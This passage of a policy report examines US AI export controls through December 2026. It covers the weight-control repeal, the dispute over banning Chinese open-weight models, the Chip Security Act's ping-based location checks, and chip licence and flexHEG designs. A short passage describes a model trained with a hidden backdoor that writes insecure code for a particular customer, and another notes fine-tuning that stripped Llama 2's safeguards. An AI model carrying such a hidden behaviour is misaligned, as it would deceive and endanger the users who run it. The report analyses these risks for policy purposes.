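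The AI Diffusion Rule already reflected much of the case for open defensive models, on the condition that open models stayed behind closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag suggests that they still do on average, but an open model could match the best closed models at finding software flaws while trailing them at most other tasks. The rule's benchmark test would not have detected this, and its exemption for published weights had no test at all.

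### Eighteen months on paper

Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration told enforcement staff to ignore it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), objects that the rule imposed new burdens on companies and insulted dozens of countries by ranking them as second-tier. It does not discuss model weights. On the same day, BIS issued guidance warning of the consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models, so the new administration was still willing to restrict chips.

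A year later, however, lawyers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Their decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), also found that Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

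The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally repealed the weight control by deleting entry 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only remote computing and does not mention the weight control. Since no exporter ever had to comply with the control, its history offers no evidence on whether a government can keep track of weights in practice, or what it would cost developers to prove whether the control covered their weights.

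### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, between the non-enforcement order and the repeal, the White House set out its own policy in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan says the United States needs leading open models "founded on American values" and that the government should create a supportive environment for them, while letting developers choose between open and closed release. One reason it gives for supporting open models is that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to a closed-model company.

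The same document recommends that the Commerce Department and White House officials explore location verification on advanced AI chips, to check that the chips are not in countries of concern. The plan covers open models under innovation and location checks under international security, and doesn't discuss how the two affect each other. They hardly conflict for an American developer, because a chip verified to be in the US can train an open model as well as a closed one. The conflict arises when the people who benefit from the open-model policy rely on Chinese models, because the chip policy aims to slow the developers of those models. Under the plan, American open models should replace the Chinese ones.

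The plan also asked government evaluators to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in AI systems from adversary countries. That concern is the best starting point for understanding the restriction officials were reportedly considering a year later.

### The dispute of July 2026

In late July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with their joint statement of 24 July on open weights. Some people also accused Anthropic, which sells only closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days.

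*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with many signatories that Microsoft has published in full, argues for open weights because they let organisations use cheaper models for routine tasks, prevent dependence on one supplier and give customers control of their own data. It asks the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation as a normal way to improve models, and says that unlawful copying from closed models calls for targeted legal and commercial measures. The letter does not mention China or export controls.

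In its reply, Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or domestic repression. This fear doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that it trains in secret for its army. His lesser fear is that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, or that the models will behave dangerously on their own. For these dangers, he thinks open weights are potentially riskier than closed ones.

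Anthropic supports three measures instead of a ban. It wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and other workarounds. It also wants the country to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which Amodei says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Finally, it supports mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones.

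The first two of these measures are less neutral toward open weights than they sound. Amodei himself says that chip controls help limit misuse indirectly, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. Anthropic's policy would not ban Kimi or GLM, but it would probably delay their releases further than the November rule is already expected to.

### Would a ban reach attackers?

Amodei objects to the ban because people who intend harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This seems right. A criminal group already breaking into a hospital's network won't delete its copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro because of a Commerce Department rule, and the rule wouldn't apply to a foreign group. The companies that would obey it use the models for ordinary work, including defending their own systems.

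A broader ban might deter a few attackers, those with the least money and skill. If it stopped American cloud companies from running Chinese models for customers and American websites from hosting the model files, it would inconvenience attackers who rely on rented American services. But an attacker with a couple of servers could still download the files from sites in other countries and run them.

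The ban makes more sense as protection for the companies that use the models. A developer could train a hidden behaviour into its model, such as writing subtly insecure code when it recognises a particular customer, and a company would be exposed even if it ran the weights on its own servers. Restricting Chinese models in power stations or military suppliers would address this risk and be much less burdensome than a ban on all companies. Officials could test the models before drafting the restriction.

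Any ban would also need a definition of a Chinese model. If an American company downloaded Kimi K3, trained it further on American data and sold the result under a new name, officials would have to decide how much extra training makes it American. They would then have to find out how much the company had done. The Diffusion Rule did set a number for this, the 25% allowance, but it relied on developers to report their own training honestly.

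The ban would restrict adapting and running open models, but only for people who follow the law, and it would not affect training or publishing in China. This is nearly the opposite of a chip control that slows training abroad and spares small users at home. Of the proposals in the dispute, only the ban plainly conflicts with spreading defensive models.

### Does openness favour defenders?

The July letter says that open models broaden defensive ability and let many teams find and fix weaknesses. Amodei rejects the idea that this *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Neither document provides measurements, so both positions depend on the strength of their arguments.

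The letter relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which has often proved secure because anyone can read the code and report flaws. The comparison holds in that researchers can test an open model without the developer's permission, look inside it and publish what they find. It fails when they find a dangerous capability. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source web server, the maintainers release a repaired version, and anyone who keeps the old one mainly endangers their own site. If a researcher finds that an open model is good at planning attacks, the developer can release a safer version, but an attacker has good reason to keep the old one, which puts other people at risk.

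The two sides also have different dangers in mind. The letter uses the example of cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find a flaw before an attacker does and can often install a repair within days. Amodei worries about biology, where a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the production of Covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine developer with an equally capable open model would still have to run trials and build factories. Both claims could be true, in which case a single policy on open models would be wrong for one of the two fields. BIS mentioned both dangers in 2025 but still adopted a single exemption.

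Amodei proposes testing each model for cyber, biological and alignment risks and basing decisions on the results. That is better than guessing, but such tests would probably bear harder on open models, because developers can't make a failing one safe by filtering its outputs or banning users, and users can undo any retraining. A strict test could therefore amount to a ban on open models above some level of ability, even if it were applied impartially. Amodei points to one possible way around this, research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which builds models so that dangerous knowledge can be separated out.

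Testing also has a jurisdiction problem. Amodei accepts that it would have to be global to be effective and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Without China, a testing law would bind American developers of open models but leave the leading Chinese developers free to publish. American defenders would then depend even more on models from China, the country that worries Washington most.

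### Commercial interests

Almost everyone in the dispute stands to gain from the position they took. AMD and Intel signed the letter and, like Nvidia, sell the chips on which open models run. Signatories such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten run open models for paying customers, so a ban on Chinese ones would remove part of what they sell. Security companies that signed, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, know more about defence than most of the others, but they can also build products on free models. Ordinary corporate users benefit from having an open alternative when they negotiate prices with OpenAI, even if they never deploy it.

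Google and OpenAI both signed the letter, although they make money from closed models. Both have also published smaller open models, so they gave up little by signing. The letter's passage on distillation suits companies that train on other models' outputs, and its condemnation of unlawful extraction from closed models suits OpenAI.

Amodei's opposition to a ban is more credible because, as he acknowledges, a ban would protect American AI companies such as Anthropic from competition. His support for other measures is less credible because they would help Anthropic. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals, a crackdown on distillation protects its models from imitation, and a large company can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small one. The measures may still be right, but a government should look for evidence on distillation and testing from people who don't sell closed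 models, just as it should discount Nvidia's view of how many chips the world needs.

### The law in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the reported ban on Chinese open models nor the mandatory testing that Anthropic wants had become law. The November rule, the main change to US export controls since the dispute, did not restrict open models. It is legal for an American company to publish the weights of a model of any size and for an American hospital to download a Chinese model.

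The same November rule tightened the restrictions on chips, so the US now has stricter chip controls but no specific export control on weights, open or closed. This also removes the link BIS made between the two in 2025. Entry 4E091 no longer restricts a developer from storing the closed weights of its best model in a data centre abroad, and the remaining barrier is the licence for the chips that would run the model.

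## Checking where chips are: the Chip Security Act

An export licence sets out where a chip may go, but BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, Tao Burga of the think tank IFP explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require checks that exported AI chips have stayed out of China and other restricted countries.

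### How a ping locates a chip

The best-known check, ping-based location verification, works out how far a chip can be from a landmark server by timing the chip's reply. A landmark server is a computer that a trusted organisation runs at a known place. The check also needs a secret key inside the chip. The H100 already has such a key, which customers can use to confirm that a chip is genuine.

The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number, using its secret key to calculate a code that nobody without the key could produce, and returns the code. The server stops the timer and checks the code against a public key the manufacturer registered for that chip. Nobody can replay an old answer, because the number is new each time. The timer runs on the server, so the chip's own clock doesn't matter.

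Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is therefore at most

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}$$

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the licence is for a data centre across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. The island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland is farther still, so a reply from either would take almost 20 milliseconds or more. The chip can't be in China, although it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Sumatra and not in Johor. (Radio signals cover 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 km. Hainan is outside that limit too.)

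The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables take indirect routes, routers add delay and the chip needs a moment to sign. All of these errors make the chip look farther away than it is, so a smuggler can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor by slowing or rerouting the traffic. For this reason, the think tank IAPS preferred delay-based checks to GPS in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It judged them much less precise than GPS but hard to falsify, and precise enough for export enforcement. It suggested combining the checks with a central registry of chips.

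### What a ping can't show

A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. A hospital in Kampala might have chips that answer a landmark server in Nairobi, about 500 km away, through an internet provider that routes the traffic via London. The round trip would take at least 130 milliseconds, so the check could only place the chips within about 13,000 km of Nairobi, an area that includes all of China. It couldn't confirm that the chips were still in Kampala. Chips close to a border raise a similar problem. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, which leaves almost no room for ordinary network delay.

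A missing reply is even harder to interpret. The chip may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall. The check also depends on the key staying secret, because it locates the key rather than the chip itself. If someone copied the key, or took control of the software that uses it, a correct answer would no longer show where the chip was.

Even a perfect check would show only where a chip is. The chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia would have passed, because they were where they were supposed to be. The November remote-access rule applies to that kind of use based on a data centre's customers, whom pings can't identify.

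### What the bill requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting servers to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the congressional record, as copied in WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*, gives the vote as 42 to 0. In June, Huizenga offered a revised version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The revision keeps the committee's one-year deadline and choice of mechanisms but loosens the text in a couple of places.

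The June version covers chips in the export class for advanced AI processors, and computers containing them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. That includes the H100. It does not cover gaming cards, ordinary central processors, network switches or any chip inside the United States.

Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a ping system that uses software or firmware (the basic software built into a device), periodic on-site audits, or an attestation, which is a regular statement that every chip is accounted for. The attestation could come from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable. An American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt would probably prefer to attest, since it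 controls its own chips and already keeps an inventory. Commerce could also accept other methods, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits under the audit option needn't be surprise audits. A smuggler who knows the date can prepare. The Supermicro indictment supports her point, since it describes people moving serial-number stickers onto dummy servers before an inspection. A ping would have been harder to fool this way because a dummy server has no chip to sign the reply.

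The bill sets the following deadlines, with dates that assume it becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to require | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule, and exported chips need a mechanism | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
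| Commerce finishes its first review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that review | December 2030 |

The original bill, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), allowed 180 days for location verification. Rehman assumes that industry pressure led to the longer, one-year timetable. One year does match the technical estimates. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a menu of checks that regulators could put in place in about a year.

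A smaller change between March and June could matter more. The committee's March text, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location. Under the June text, the rule "may" include that duty. Without it, a company could learn that the location of some of its chips could no longer be confirmed and not report it unless Commerce asked.

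The bill also addresses the fear that a location check could become remote control. It cannot be read as directing Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it working outside an approved area. The bill does not ban these requirements, though. A separate clause preserves the government's other export-control powers, so a Commerce Secretary who wanted kill switches would keep any existing authority to require them but get no new mandate from this bill.

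### Cost and prospects

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees under the committee's version, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. It puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year. That figure covers only the information that companies without a licence requirement would have to hand over. The office treats chip security mechanisms as a condition of getting a licence, and by law such conditions don't count as mandates, so the estimate excludes the cost of building and running a verification system.

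In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the Chinese government's objections. The last obstacle was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, whose support Political Wire reported on 3 December in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to publish the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, but as of 4 December it had not. Faisal describes the act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests companies will still have a choice of methods.

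### CSET's assessment

Most of the public argument has come from people who want the bill passed or stopped. In September 2026, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The paper is more useful because it supports location checks only with reservations.

The researchers compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings were more robust than other ways of locating a device, and than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in chips for examination. They also cost less than physical inspections and scale better. The researchers recommend using pings as the routine check and sending inspectors to investigate leads.

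Their design makes a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. This answers an objection in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that tracking doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a reseller and a cloud company, each of which knows only its own customer. CSET also wants a third party, certified by BIS, to run the landmark and reporting servers, because a chip designer that ran them would have a conflict of interest in policing its own customers.

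CSET would let each company choose its method at first, then have BIS settle on a standard after a testing period. The June bill takes a similar approach, though it permits but doesn't require Commerce to keep a central record of chips and their users.

The researchers call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". They expect location checks to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. A front company that can now ship its servers to China and do nothing more would have to keep the chips responding from the approved country or explain why they had stopped. But the researchers also believe the method has significant shortcomings, which limit its net value and have received too little attention.

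Staffing is likely to be one practical limit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. If the scheme covered a million chips abroad and 1% failed a check in a given month, mostly because of faults and bad connections, there would be 10,000 alerts that month. The ten extra employees in the budget estimate would also be writing regulations and processing licences, so they could follow up very few of the alerts.

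### Is a location check a backdoor?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches. Beijing was also trying to create a market for domestic chips, so its security concern is hard to separate from its trade policy. Still, the episode showed how easily a proposal in Congress could become a reason not to buy American chips, even before any chip had the feature.

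In the United States, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a related argument in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, objecting that the mechanisms could themselves be a security weakness. The worry is reasonable for any code that answers messages from outside, particularly code in the firmware of the most valuable chips in a data centre, where a flaw could affect every customer at once. The center was discussing the original bill, which would also have had officials study mechanisms to check a chip's workload, degrade its performance or shut it down.

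Supporters reply that a location check gives nobody access to the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund contrasts it with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device whose built-in keys would have let law enforcement read private communications. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* adds that the bill doesn't call for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. They are right about the design, because a signed reply reveals only that a particular chip exists and roughly how far away it is. The officials who run the landmark server can't use the reply to stop the chip.

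The supporters' reassurance about surveillance is weaker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location data stays with companies, which would notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the June text, however, Commerce may record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and may require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information. A bank in Brazil could fairly say that this lets the American government keep a list of who owns its computers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether measures of this kind would preserve foreign trust in American technology. That depends partly on what other chips buyers can get. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so for now most buyers will probably accept the checks but resent them. The bill also lets Commerce waive its requirements,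 under strict conditions, if competition from foreign chips makes them an undue burden.

The industry also objected that the technology might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who has his own plan for chips that need a licence to run, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's technical staff had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is one legislator's recollection, since the staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, but Nvidia's conduct since then fits it.

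### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records are used in BIS audits (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of over 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the tool covers around 1% of the total, even if every covered chip is a recent one.

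Nvidia is sensibly starting with cloud companies, since smugglers can use one as a front. If every chip had run Fleet Intelligence, the roughly 50,000 processors that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed's sites would have been missing from the records much sooner, although someone at Nvidia or BIS would still have had to ask why.

The tool falls well short of what CSET recommends. Nvidia both operates it and sells the chips, which is the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wanted a third party to remove. The requirement is a commercial condition that Nvidia could relax, and it doesn't cover other makers' chips or foreign buyers that use their chips themselves rather than renting them out. A hospital or bank abroad with its own servers benefits from this last gap, but the defence bill could close it.

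### Effects on open models and defenders abroad

A location check neither identifies nor limits the model a chip runs. The landmark server receives a signed number and measures a delay, and neither depends on whether the chip is idle, analysing malware with GLM-5.2 or training a new model. Commerce could learn from its records that a Kenyan bank owns eight H100s, but not what the bank does with them. A chip that fails the check keeps working while someone investigates. The check directly controls none of the four steps that bring an open model to a defender.

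The Act could indirectly affect the supply of open models. Smuggled chips probably supply a large part of China's AI compute, so a check that stopped the flow would slow the laboratories that publish the leading open models. The effect would be gradual, because smugglers have no reason to let chips already in China respond to location checks from American servers, and Commerce could take until December 2027 to make the new mechanisms compulsory. Chinese companies could also keep renting chips in permitted locations, as far as the remote-access rule allows.

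The direct burden falls on defenders outside the United States who own data-centre chips, and it is heaviest for those who keep their machines off the internet. A power company may run an open model on an isolated network so that records of a break-in never leave the building. A ping carries none of those records, but the company would have to open a route through its defences to let it in and out. Audits would avoid this, but an inspector's visit costs about as much for the thirteen H100s that a trillion-weight model needs as for a few hundred, so the cost per chip is far higher for small owners. The attestation option favours American companies and organisations that Commerce already trusts, and a provincial hospital in Malaysia is unlikely to be among them.

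Hospitals with poor connections, like the one in Kampala, would also fail checks more often than a data centre in Singapore, and each failure could bring questions from a supplier or from BIS. More landmark servers in Africa and South America would help, but officials building a system to watch smuggling routes in Southeast Asia may not add those early. The bill does ask Commerce to allow for other countries' data-privacy and data-localisation laws, which restrict sending information abroad.

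None of this applies to a volunteer who runs a smaller open model on a gaming card, or to any defender in the United States. The bill might make things easier for foreign buyers of the larger chips, because Commerce would have to consider recommending looser export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. If the rules were loosened, a Malaysian hospital that now needs a licence for its thirteen H100s might be able to buy them without one, in return for letting a server check where they are.

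## Chips that enforce limits: operating licences and flexHEG

A location check leaves a suspect chip running. Several researchers have proposed stronger measures, in which the chip itself stops, slows down or blocks a particular computation when its owner lacks permission. They want the limit inside the chip because an inspector can learn little from outside it. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from forbidden ones.

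### How an operating licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licence design that might run on existing chips after a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that lists its serial number, the chip it is for, and how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that chip may run. The regulator signs the file, and the chip's firmware checks the signature against the regulator's public key.

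When the chip starts up, the firmware looks for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip number and a higher serial number than any it has already used. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number and adds the licence's allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If there isn't one, the chip does no computation and returns an error message that another licence is needed.

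Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a data-centre chip, it lasts

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 590{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 6.8\ \text{days}$$

Approved owners would barely notice the licensing, because software could request and load new licences automatically. An owner with an isolated network could email the regulator a list of chip numbers and carry the licences in by hand. However, in this simple version, a chip loses the rest of its current licence whenever it powers off.

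The design relies on permission that expires rather than a shutdown command, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider this the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The chip need not stop completely. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-hour job would take more than four days.

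If each licence lasts a week and an owner holds four, the chips can keep running for up to four weeks after the regulator stops issuing licences. A regulator who wants to halt chips in an emergency will therefore prefer short licences and small stocks, while a hospital that keeps its servers offline will want the opposite. Hardware also limits how short licences can be. The safest place to record used licences is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one used per licence, week-long licences would exhaust the supply in under two years.

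A cycle count shows how long a chip has run but not what it has computed. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and for traffic between chips, so a licence could use those units instead. But a billion operations would use up the same amount of the allowance whether the chip was writing malware or analysing it. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a fast process on the chip does the counting, and a slow process outside it decides who gets the next licence. Any judgement about harm has to be made by people in the slow process.

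### Limiting how chips connect

RAND researchers have also proposed the "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a pre-approved group of partners. BIS once asked for comments on a similar idea, which would limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

Such a limit would hinder large training runs because the chips have to keep combining their adjustments to the model's weights. For a trillion-weight model with two bytes per adjustment, each exchange involves 2,000 gigabytes. If each group of chips could send only 1 gigabyte per second, one exchange would take 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes, and a training run with 100,000 exchanges would spend more than six years on communication alone. The limit would not noticeably slow a hospital running the finished model on thirteen chips, because all of its heavy traffic stays inside the group.

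Developers have been learning to train models with much less communication, which weakens the case for this idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for hardware limits as part of a worldwide pause, but according to Ansari, it also calls the long-term value of networking limits increasingly questionable. It cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the six years in the example above to 23 days. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Those models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can work for frontier models, but limits take years to build into chips, so they would have to work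 against the training methods in use by then.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing group membership by encrypting the links between chips, so that only approved partners can read each other's messages. This would also let an owner prove which chips worked together. It would measure the group's size and traffic volume, but those figures would not show whether a small group of chips was helping to attack a hospital or defend one.

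### FlexHEG

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would examine the computation itself. David Dalrymple developed the original concept and co-wrote *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report that the British research agency ARIA commissioned. In the report's design, a sealed enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. All instructions and data going to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

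The guarantee processor keeps track of work by issuing signed receipts. Suppose devices A, B and C each do part of a training run. Each attaches a receipt to its partial result, stating how many operations went into it, and the next device adds these up. If device *i* contributed *f<sub>i</sub>* operations, the final receipt could state only that

$$\sum_i f_i < L$$

for some agreed limit *L*. The developer can then prove that a model stayed under the limit without revealing the exact total, the data or the weights. Receipts can also include hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the file. With them, a developer can show which data or code it used. An owner could even show that no secret training took place, by presenting receipts that account for the full capacity of every chip.

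An owner might use the processor only to prove things to others, but it can also enforce rules, for example by blocking any operation that would take a training run past *L*. It can also make a licence selective, so that only very large training runs need a signature. Rules arrive as signed firmware updates, and the signer might be the owner, one government, or a group of states that must agree. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require an update every three months, for example, and stop working without it.

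FlexHEG could therefore measure far more than a licence meter could, including total operations, the code that ran, the data that went in and the devices that received the results. But it couldn't identify the purpose of the results. Petrie and colleagues write that when a model searches a computer system for vulnerabilities, the chip cannot determine "whether the intent is to repair or to exploit" them. The search is the same computation whether the user plans to fix the vulnerabilities or attack the system.

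Developers could also get around a limit by training several specialist networks, each below the limit, and adding a simple program that sends each question to the right one. The guarantee processor would have no obvious way to detect that the networks belong together. Petrie and colleagues think that a system made of small networks would be weaker, and that regulators could allow for this workaround by setting limits conservatively. They also worry that once weights leave the flexHEG system unencrypted, anyone can train them further on ordinary chips, a problem more relevant to open models.

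### One licence rule and three users

Suppose every H100 needs a new licence every 30 days, and the authority renews it only for owners who have passed a safety audit. A laboratory is training a frontier model on 100,000 H100s. A hospital runs a downloaded trillion-weight security model on 13 H100s, and a university spends ten days fine-tuning the same model on 64. At peak speed, the laboratory's chips can perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 30 days, the hospital's 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> in the same period, and the university's 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> in ten days. The laboratory's total is several thousand times either of the others.

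The rule ignores this difference. The hospital needs an audit meant for frontier laboratories, and if its paperwork is late, its chips stop or slow to 1% of normal speed, perhaps during an intrusion. There are three obvious ways to spare smaller users.

A cluster-size cap would exempt any group of up to, say, 128 chips with only a slow connection to the outside. The hospital and the university would both qualify. So would anyone else with 128 chips, which at peak speed could perform 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, nearly two-thirds of what it takes to train a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. At a more realistic half of peak speed, the training run would take about three years. A group could finish it sooner by combining several exempt clusters with low-communication training methods.

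An exempt allocation would instead give each owner a free monthly allowance. If the allowance were 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the hospital and the university would stay within it even at peak speed, while the laboratory would exceed it more than 2,500 times over. But a developer could evade the limit by dividing its chips among front companies, as smugglers already do. The laboratory would need about 2,600 of them, which is impractical, but someone who wanted 10<sup>25</sup> operations over six months, the amount of training at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would need only seventeen. To prevent this, the authority would have to know who really owns each chip, so even the exempt small users would have to be registered.

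In the third design, chips run signed programs and models from an approved list without a licence. This suits the hospital if its model is on the list, but it suits the university badly, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and its fingerprint no longer matches the approved one. The authority could approve the fine-tuning program instead, but people could use the same program to remove a model's safeguards, as researchers did with Llama 2.

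| Rule | Laboratory | Hospital | University | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every chip | Needs one | Needs one | Needs one | Stockpiling licences, or forging them with a stolen key |
| Exemption for clusters of up to 128 chips | Needs one | Exempt | Exempt | Training across many small clusters |
| Exemption below 10<sup>23</sup> operations a month per owner | Needs one | Exempt | Exempt | Dividing chips among front companies |
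| Exemption for approved code and models | Needs one for new training | Exempt once its model is approved | Needs approval for each new version | Misusing an approved model |

The cluster cap seems the best of these for open defensive models, because it doesn't require anyone to know who the hospital is or which model it runs. Larger clusters could also require a licence. The drawback is that the cap also exempts a criminal with thirteen chips and a stripped copy of the same model. Petrie and colleagues accept this, arguing that people who want a small amount of unrestricted computing power can practically always find it, so restricting small users would achieve almost nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line and considers only the use of thousands of chips for several months.

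A rule with such an exemption would restrict only training, at least for small defenders, and not the other three steps that bring an open model to them. Its supporters shouldn't promise that it would reduce misuse of models already available for download, because it would have no effect on that misuse.

### How close the technology is

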